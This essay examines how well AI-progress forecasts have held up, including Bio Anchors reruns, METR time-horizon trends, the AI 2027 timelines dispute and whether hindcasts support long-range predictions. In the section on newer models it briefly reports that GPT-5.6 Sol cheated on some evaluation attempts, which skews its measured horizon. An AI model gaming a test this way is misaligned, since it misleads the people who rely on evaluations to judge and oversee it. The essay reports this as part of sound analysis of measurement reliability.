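Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated what AI systems can do. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem.

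These underestimates shouldn't be treated as independent errors, because they come largely from the same few years of unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. This is also a reason for caution about the accuracy of AI Digest's respondents, most of whom already expected AI to advance quickly.

The choice of questions can reverse the direction of the errors. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four of those had been too optimistic, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a site that collects them will include many that overstate progress. The site names no author and has settled only five predictions, so it is mainly useful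 for illustrating this selection effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether people forecast benchmarks better than real-world effects. The AI Digest results fit the idea that they do, and Epoch AI suggests this could be because there is less good data on real-world effects from which to extend a trend. But benchmark forecasts were badly wrong in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP. *AI 2027* was also more accurate about OpenAI's revenue in 2025 than about SWE-bench Verified, though its revenue forecast for September 2026 was much too low, at $38 billion a year for the largest company when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

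There is better evidence that forecasts were more accurate about technical or commercial progress than about how society would react to it. Both AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* predicted that the public would become concerned about AI sooner than it did, at least as measured by the polls chosen for each forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning, and roughly how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, which mostly didn't happen. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI companies' work by mid-2026, but the companies still compete.

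Most forecasters, including Todd, got one broad social prediction right. They expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't. But the simplest reference forecast, which assumes no change, would have made the same prediction over such a short period.

Nardo's list comes from reading old scenarios after the outcomes were known, which requires deciding which sentences count as predictions and what would make them true. Forecasters who grade a fixed list every year also have to make some of these judgments. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 59 of its predictions from 2018 to 2024, with 31 correct, 8 partly correct and 20 wrong. That is a success rate of 53%, or 59% with half credit for the partly correct ones.

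Whether a 53% hit rate is good depends on how likely the predicted events were. The report's publishers say it shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because many of the predictions were of unusual events, such as a particular company takeover collapsing. Judging whether the publishers did better than chance would require a probability for each prediction, or at least an estimate of how often such events happen, which a list of hits and misses doesn't include.

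## Can a model of AI progress be tested by running it from an earlier date?

Researchers can rerun a quantitative model of AI progress years later, from an earlier date or with corrected inputs, but they cannot do this with a survey respondent's judgement.

### A date from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimates when developers might be able to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It estimates how far AI is from AGI and how fast it is progressing, then divides the first by the second.

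The distance is the gap between the computation that went into the best AI of the day and the computation AGI would need. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts the best AI, OpenAI's GPT-3, at about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Nobody knew how much computation AGI would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of five guesses inspired by biology. One was the computing capacity of a human brain. The highest, 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of all the calculation that animal brains did over the course of evolution.

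The speed is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, then

years to AGI = log(operations needed / operations available) / log(g)

Cotra's forecast dates centred on the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that added a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

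In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measured growth rates and got a date of about 2030. The published figures for the size of the correction differ. The retrospective compares an assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year with a measured 10.7-fold, while Crox compared 2.5-fold with 12-fold. The table applies the formula to a gap of 10¹², about the size of Cotra's, starting in 2020.

| Growth rate | Per year | Years needed | Date |
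|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, according to Crox | 2.5× | 30 | 2050 |
| Assumed, according to the retrospective | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured, according to the retrospective | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |
| Measured, according to Crox | 12× | 11 | 2031 |

The two measured figures differ because they use different estimates of the growth in computing power. The retrospective multiplies separate estimates for spending, chip prices and the length of training runs to get 3.6, then multiplies that by 3.0 for better algorithms. Crox started from Epoch AI's estimate that the total computation in training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, and also multiplied by three. The difference between the two figures barely affects the date.

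The gap between the assumed figures matters more. Crox's 2.5 follows from Davidson's settings, in which computing power grows about 1.9-fold a year, algorithms add roughly another quarter, and slow improvement in chips makes up the rest. The 3.6 is harder to explain. It is also the retrospective's figure for measured growth in computing power alone, so it may be there by mistake.

The sources agree that the largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on an easy benchmark but not yet on AGI. Later research suggested that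 she should have raised it, because progress tends to be slower on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements.

On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about 30% of the shortfall, and the rest was already in the AlexNet data. A fair hindcast from 2020 could therefore correct only her adjustment. Crox used measurements from 2020 to 2025, which nobody had when Cotra wrote. She had also warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

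### Inputs without an outcome

Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved its forecast date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², and that change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Allowing for slower future growth brought the average across scenarios to about 2030.

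The lower requirement is based on a judgement that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. The retrospective attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but much of the change came from the 2.5% guess.

Climate scientists can correct the forcing in an old projection and then compare the projected warming with thermometer readings. Crox corrected the inputs in much the same way, but had no outcome to compare the result with, because nobody has built AGI. The rerun shows that people had underestimated the growth of effective compute. It can't show whether AGI arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, or what that level is. The retrospective also says that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but agreement with other people's forecasts doesn't test a model.

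Checking intermediate predictions can help a little. Crox's central scenario expected leading AI companies' revenue to grow three- to tenfold in 2025, and it grew about 4.8-fold. But many models that predict very different dates for AGI would also have predicted growth in that range.

An examiner can also check whether a model's forecast included enough uncertainty to cover errors in the model. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it for using fixed numbers for quantities such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had entered a range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress, her model would have assigned a higher probability to early dates.

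### How METR measures a time horizon

A model that forecasts something measurable within months is easier to test. The usual choice is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from a second to about 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had 13 AI models attempt them.

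For each AI model, they fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had an h of about 50 minutes. If β is 0.86, the curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a ten-minute task, in line with the researchers' finding that 80% horizons are about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

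A time horizon of 50 minutes refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. The AI usually finishes faster. The human times come from people new to the code. In one check, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the software's maintainers.

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months across models from 2019 to 2025. Kwa and colleagues added that growth might have sped up in 2024.

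### A forecast from February 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from 50 minutes and doubling every seven months gives

50 × 2^(9/7) ≈ 122 minutes

METR's measurement, published on 19 December, was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the forecast was 1.2 doublings too low. A forecast of no change from 50 minutes would have been 2.5 doublings too low. Using squared error in doublings, the trend's skill is therefore 1 − (1.2/2.5)², or about 0.76. We measure error in doublings because an error of an hour is large for a ten-minute horizon but small for a 40-hour one.

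This forecast hardly needs hindcasting, because METR published the seven-month trend before the outcome occurred. But a modeller working in 2026 could defend other rates that were available in spring 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) quotes two of them from the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Doubling time | Basis | Forecast for November 2025 | Error, in doublings | Skill against no change |
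|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | All models since 2019 | 2 h 2 min | 1.2 too low | 0.76 |
| 4.5 months | The *AI 2027* group's central estimate | 3 h 20 min | 0.5 too low | 0.96 |
| 3.5 months | Models since 2024 | 4 h 57 min | 0.04 too high | Above 0.99 |

Someone who knows the outcome can make the forecast almost perfect by leaving out the models from before 2024. Leaving them out is reasonable because progress had visibly changed, but in early 2025 it was also reasonable to distrust a trend based on a few recent models. For a hindcast to be fair, the modeller must fix the rule for choosing the window without seeing the result.

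The measurement isn't precise enough to show which of these forecasts is most accurate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and all three forecasts fall inside it. If the true value were at the bottom of the interval, the seven-month trend would be the most accurate of the three and the 3.5-month trend the least. One of the main contributors to the original study wrote in a later METR note that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

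METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks instead of 170, revised the horizons to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. With these values, the same seven-month forecast has a skill of 0.78. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and Sonnet's stayed the same, the skill would be 0.85.

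### Newer models and the end of the scale

The next table extends the 2025 forecasts to later models, again starting from 50 minutes in February 2025.

| Model | Months since February 2025 | Measured 50% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 2 min | 4 h 57 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 11 h 59 min | 2 h 36 min | 8 h 8 min |
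| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | 4 h 4 min | 20 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 at most | About a work week | 6 h 40 min | 53 hours |

The seven-month trend has fallen far behind the measured time horizons, and the 3.5-month trend has done well. But the measurements are becoming less reliable as the models improve. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

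METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends on how it counts the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and an examiner could support very different forecasts by choosing among them.

In November 2026, METR extended the scale with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for it. Faisal also gives a recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for the seven-month trend.

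Even without new tasks, the estimate for a single model can change a lot. In a March 2026 analysis, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fall happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task. Leaving out METR's public tasks, which the model might in principle have seen in training, cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

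The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This helps a hindcast, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out when we score in doublings. An error would not cancel if the people who attempted the longest tasks were more skilled than the others, because those tasks would look too short and growth would look too slow.

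A doubling may also take more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so a modeller who knew this in February 2025 might have predicted a slowdown. That forecast would have been less accurate than the simple trend.

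For comparison, Cotra made a forecast without knowing the outcome. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate in case the recent, faster trend continued. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the outcome is already near the top of her range. She knew about both trends and chose a number between them, which is some evidence that the 3.5-month rate is easier to prefer in hindsight.

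### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than the company's engineers. One version of the model extends METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes in 2025 until it reaches a threshold, which one forecaster set at six weeks and another at ten years.

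The forecasters gave about 40% probability each to an exponential curve and a "superexponential" one. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes 4.5 months. On the superexponential curve, the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, t approaches 45 months but never exceeds it, so the horizon becomes infinite less than four years after the start, regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

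titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, argued that the model had "very little empirical validation". The 10% strongly affects the result, but the forecasters gave no range for it and little reason for choosing that value. They suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier for people than going from one day to two, and that the trend had recently sped up. titotal replied that a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this particular curve, because it would also fit a one-off change to a faster exponential.

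Running the curve backwards is a simple test. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, had a 50% horizon between 0.5 and 3 seconds, according to the METR note. That is 10 to 12.6 doublings below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out six years later. At one doubling every seven months, those doublings take 5.8 to 7.3 years. On the superexponential curve they take 7 to 10.3 years, which would put GPT-2's ability in early 2018 at the latest, at least a year too early. The seven-month trend has an advantage because METR fitted it to these models, but any long-run account of the trend should pass this test, and the superexponential curve fails it.

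The forecasters could answer that they meant the curve to start in 2025. In that case, past data can't count as evidence for or against it.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied to the critique and paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes. They agreed to fix several, but stood by their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They and titotal disagreed mainly about whether to model effects for which no data exist. Lifland thought it important to include a best guess for every relevant factor. He accepted that having so many freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts, and that he had probably tuned some parameters towards what he already believed. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomes the critique but concludes that in several places titotal requires too close a match with past data.

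AI had barely begun to automate AI research before 2025, so no hindcast could test how much that automation will speed up progress. Leaving it out of the model would also be a strong assumption. But a match with past horizons supports only the part of the model that was already in effect in the past, and the early dates the model forecasts depend heavily on the rest.

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. This is close to the 28 minutes or so that both the superexponential and exponential models give for that month when started in April 2025. For the end of the year they give 65 and 60 minutes respectively, so nine months of data would not be enough to distinguish them. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a 2025 thread started by tdo, called the GPT-5 measurement strong evidence against the superexponential model because a graph published with *AI 2027* showed four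 hours by the end of 2025, but that graph contained an error.

The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025. One reader who looked through it quickly saw no attempt to validate it on past data. The model's forecasts also depend heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes. The METR note reports that changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Another reader set it so that the time horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, as it arguably had until then, and got an arrival date of 2042.

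### Hindsight that a rerun can't remove

A modeller could rerun the seven-month trend from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR originally estimated GPT-4's time horizon at 5.4 minutes. Doubling that every seven months for the 23 months until Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release gives 53 minutes, close to the 56 METR measured for that model. But the test is circular, because METR used that measurement to help estimate the seven-month doubling time.

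The modeller can remove that problem by using only GPT-2 and GPT-4 to estimate the rate. This gives a doubling time of 5.2 to 7.3 months, depending on GPT-2's uncertain horizon, and a forecast between 49 minutes and 1 hour 53 minutes. The outcome is still inside that range. But nobody was measuring time horizons in 2023. The modeller also knows that the trend continued, and wouldn't be rerunning the forecast if the trend had collapsed in 2024.

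**The choice of benchmark** is a form of selection too. Time horizons attracted attention because they rose steadily over years when other benchmarks quickly reached their maximum scores. Other sets of tasks would have given different results. The METR note reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It also mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs on which OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of success. If price fairly reflects how many hours a job takes, METR's method would have found no meaningful horizon for these jobs.

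Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on them directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November update useful.

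Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He got the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on a different index, so the ratios combine several uncertain steps. Still, a model of AI progress could pass every hindcast on METR's tasks and be far off in predicting how AI performs on ordinary work.

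Revised data can change the result of a hindcast even if the method stays the same. In METR's January 2026 revision, GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 56 to 60. Extrapolating from GPT-4 with a seven-month doubling time then predicts 34 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 0.8 doublings too low instead of 0.1. The revision also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A modeller who fits the latest table only up to February 2025 will therefore get a steeper trend than the data available then showed, and so a better forecast for Opus 4.5. A fair test has to use the table as METR first published it.

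**Independent tests** are also scarce. The six years from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet contain only eight separate nine-month periods, and Kwa and colleagues had 13 models across them. These models share methods, so their results aren't independent. The Bio Anchors retrospective identifies a single bend in the time-horizon trend, around 2024, when developers began to have models spend more computation on each answer. Whether to use a doubling time of seven months or 3.5 months depends mostly on how to treat that bend.

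## Does a good fit to the past support forecasts of the distant future?

Forecasters often use a good hindcast to support a much longer forecast. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method forecast past questions well.
2. The future questions resemble the past ones in whatever made the method succeed.
3. So the method will probably forecast the future questions well.

A hindcast can provide evidence that a method works on past questions, though tuning and selection can weaken that evidence. It provides much less evidence that future questions resemble past ones, especially if those questions lie further ahead than any in the test. Two methods can also score equally well on the past but give incompatible forecasts. At least one of those forecasts must be wrong, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer either method.

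### Four curves through the same data

An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, then fitted four curves to the growth of ability over time. Under the linear curve, the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power-law curve can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off.

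Moss compared the curves by estimating how well each would predict an observation left out of the fit, using the logarithmic score. The total scores differed by at most about six points, and he concluded that the curves fit equally well, although their forecasts differ by years.

| Curve | Mean date for a one-month horizon | Mean date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
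| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power-law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None |

A 125-year horizon is 1,500 times as long as a one-month horizon, a difference of about 10.6 doublings. These doublings take nearly four years on the linear curve and 25 months on the quadratic curve, an average of 2.4 months each on the latter. None of them has happened yet, so the data contain no direct evidence about their speed.

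Each interval in the table also assumes that its curve is the right one, so reporting only one interval understates the uncertainty. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because he treated the human working times as exact.

Adding more history didn't settle which curve fit best. A METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2 would probably favour the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores were within about three points of each other.

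The choice of curve also matters more than a large error in the measurements. Moss argues that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, which METR's researchers dispute. If he is right, the forecast date for reaching a 125-year horizon at 80% success is 10 to 20 months later. Switching from the quadratic to the linear curve moves the date for 50% success by 31 months.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) gives a reason to expect growth to level off. It proposes that the basic abilities of language models had already plateaued, and that developers then temporarily boosted them by teaching models to reason. It fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data to find the inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

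On this kind of S-shaped curve, the inflection point comes at half the final level. In November 2025, the best time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so anyone who concluded that growth had passed its inflection point would have expected a ceiling below ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within three months. That would rule out this particular curve, but one with a much higher ceiling would still fit, because such curves look exponential until they approach the inflection point.

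Forecasts of very long horizons also depend on how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the roughly steady relationship between length and difficulty that holds for most of METR's tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, 125 years is more than 8,000 times as long. The measured horizon could jump after a small improvement in ability if difficulty barely rose over part of that range, or stall while ability kept improving if difficulty rose steeply.

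### When two causes grow together

Extending a trend into the future assumes that whatever drove it will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that computing power and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. A curve based on the date and a curve based on computing power therefore fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ if growth in computing power slows.

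Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much adding more of it helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, time horizons that doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

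Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power, which imply slower growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

The researchers also tested part of the mechanism by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose larger versions used more computing power but the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with computing power at a similar rate across the families, over about four orders of magnitude. The researchers consider this supportive but not decisive evidence, partly because the relationship flattened somewhat at the highest levels of computing power.

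The assumption of constant growth already looks doubtful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's revised estimates that time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023. If growth in computing power didn't speed up by a similar amount, something else has also been driving time horizons.

### Climate models with the same present and different futures

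Climate scientists have a similar problem, because their models' simulations of the present climate have improved while the range of estimates for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide) has widened. The range was 1.8 to 5.6°C in the latest completed round of the international comparison of climate models, up from 2.1 to 4.7°C in the round before. *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections* (Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues, 2023) reports that a major review found no direct relationship between sensitivity and 20th-century warming, partly because the cooling from aerosols is so uncertain.

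Hourdin and colleagues produced much of this range from a single French model with a published sensitivity of 4.6°C. They varied 18 atmospheric parameters and kept the combinations of values that matched 14 features of today's average climate closely enough. Nine combinations passed, and the four they ran in the full model gave sensitivities from 3.7 to 5.3°C.

The least and most sensitive versions of the climate model matched the present climate about as well as the published one. The modelling centre would probably have accepted either if it had found that version first. In a test that abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the most sensitive version reached 5.5°C of warming around year 17, and the least sensitive around year 65.

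The IPCC's 2021 assessment judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C, a range that excluded the hottest models. Assessors were able to narrow down which model results should inform projections because they had evidence about sensitivity that didn't come from the models' fit to recent temperatures, including studies of clouds and of ancient climates.

Filtering climate models by past warming alone is riskier. The French centre ran its published model 33 times from different starting states, and five runs produced 20th-century trends compatible with observations. In those five, a slow natural oscillation offset part of the recent warming. An assessor who saw only one run could have accepted or rejected the model by chance.

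When Hourdin and colleagues compared the climate model versions at the same level of global warming instead of in the same year, the maps of temperature change were much more alike. A model that overestimates warming can therefore be wrong about when the world reaches a given temperature and still give useful information about regional conditions at that temperature.

### Do accurate forecasters see further?

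In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts forecast both near-term events and risks up to 2100. The tournament was partly designed to test whether we should trust the long-range views of those who forecast the near future best. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

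On the results so far, weighting participants by their short-term accuracy wouldn't favour either the worried or the unworried. Short-term skill may still matter for long-term judgement, because nobody knows which views about 2100 are right. Short-term accuracy is also a noisy measure of skill here, because many of the questions were about unlikely events.

Few long-range forecasts have come due. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises because many of the forecasts were too vague to score, and the information needed to check others was hard to find.

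One exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a reference forecast that always gives the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time. The skill scores are rough because the published Brier scores have only two decimals.

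| Forecast | Years ahead | Forecasters' Brier score | Reference's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, by specialists | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| | 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| | 25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Border changes, by specialists or others | 5 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The forecasters' errors grew as they looked further ahead, partly because the questions got harder. Few countries change their nuclear status in five years, so anyone who forecasts "no change" does well. Over 25 years more countries change, and the reference forecast gets worse too. By 25 years, skill on border questions had mostly disappeared, while the nuclear specialists still achieved about half of the possible improvement over the reference forecast.

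The evidence is limited. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and the nuclear results depend on just India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so accuracy may fall more quickly on faster-moving ones, such as technology.

They then fitted a curve to the errors and extended it to 100 years. On that curve, the nuclear specialists still beat a constant forecast of 50%, while forecasts of border changes stopped beating it soon after 50 years. But the curve was fitted to errors at only three time horizons and extended to four times the longest of them, and a constant 50% forecast is easy to beat when events are rare.

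The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war. For the next ten years, the specialists' average was 5% and the others' was 13%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates for 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate over ten years doesn't help us choose a 100-year estimate.

The specialists' estimates were at least more consistent. A constant risk of 5% per decade adds up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over a century, which matches their estimate. By the same calculation, the others' 13% per decade would give 75%, but they estimated 42%. However, a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

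Economic data allow tests on many more cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested simple statistical models on 10 variables across several countries. Some models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none was at 50. One of these was a random walk, which adds a random step to the latest value each year, so its range of likely outcomes widens the further ahead it forecasts. Good calibration at 25 years therefore means that the stated uncertainty was about right, but the forecasts could still be imprecise.

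### The case for using hindcasts anyway

A good hindcast can't establish a long-range forecast, but a bad one can greatly weaken the case for it. Anyone defending a method that misses the past by a wide margin needs a specific reason to expect it to do better in the future. One such method is the superexponential curve from the *AI 2027* model, which put GPT-2 too early.

Ignoring track records completely is also hard to justify. Tetlock and colleagues argue that doing so means being certain that some abrupt change has made those records worthless.

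A mechanism can also support longer forecasts than a fitted curve can, if researchers test its parts separately. The climate projections of 1970 had this advantage because they rested on physics rather than a temperature trend. Whitfill and colleagues' test on Llama and Qwen makes modest progress towards this by checking the effect of computing power without relying on the date. The nuclear specialists seem to have had a mechanism too. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions could reproduce much of their judgement, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and felt its existence was threatened.

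Even after tests confirm the parts of a mechanism, one of them may behave differently outside the tested range, or a new part may become important.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Feedback from AI doing AI research may affect progress in the distant future, but it barely shows up in the record up to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues leave it out by assuming that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits progress.

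In an appendix, they sketch a version that includes labour, L, by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where α is the weight on labour. The past growth of A can't fix α by itself, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that, in continuously compounded annual rates, algorithms improved at 1.25 (3.5-fold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate) and computing power grew at 1.19 (a doubling every seven months). Suppose also that research labour grew at 0.86, the central value in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. For each α, one value of λ/β reproduces this history:

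λ/β = 1.25 / ((1 − α) × 1.19 + α × 0.86)

If AI does all the research labour, so that L grows in proportion to A, and computing power stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if αλ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

| Weight on labour, α | λ/β that matches the past | α × λ/β | Progress with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.61 | Slows down |
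| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.26 | Speeds up |

Both versions match past growth exactly, but in one, AI research takes off without any extra computing power, and in the other it fades.

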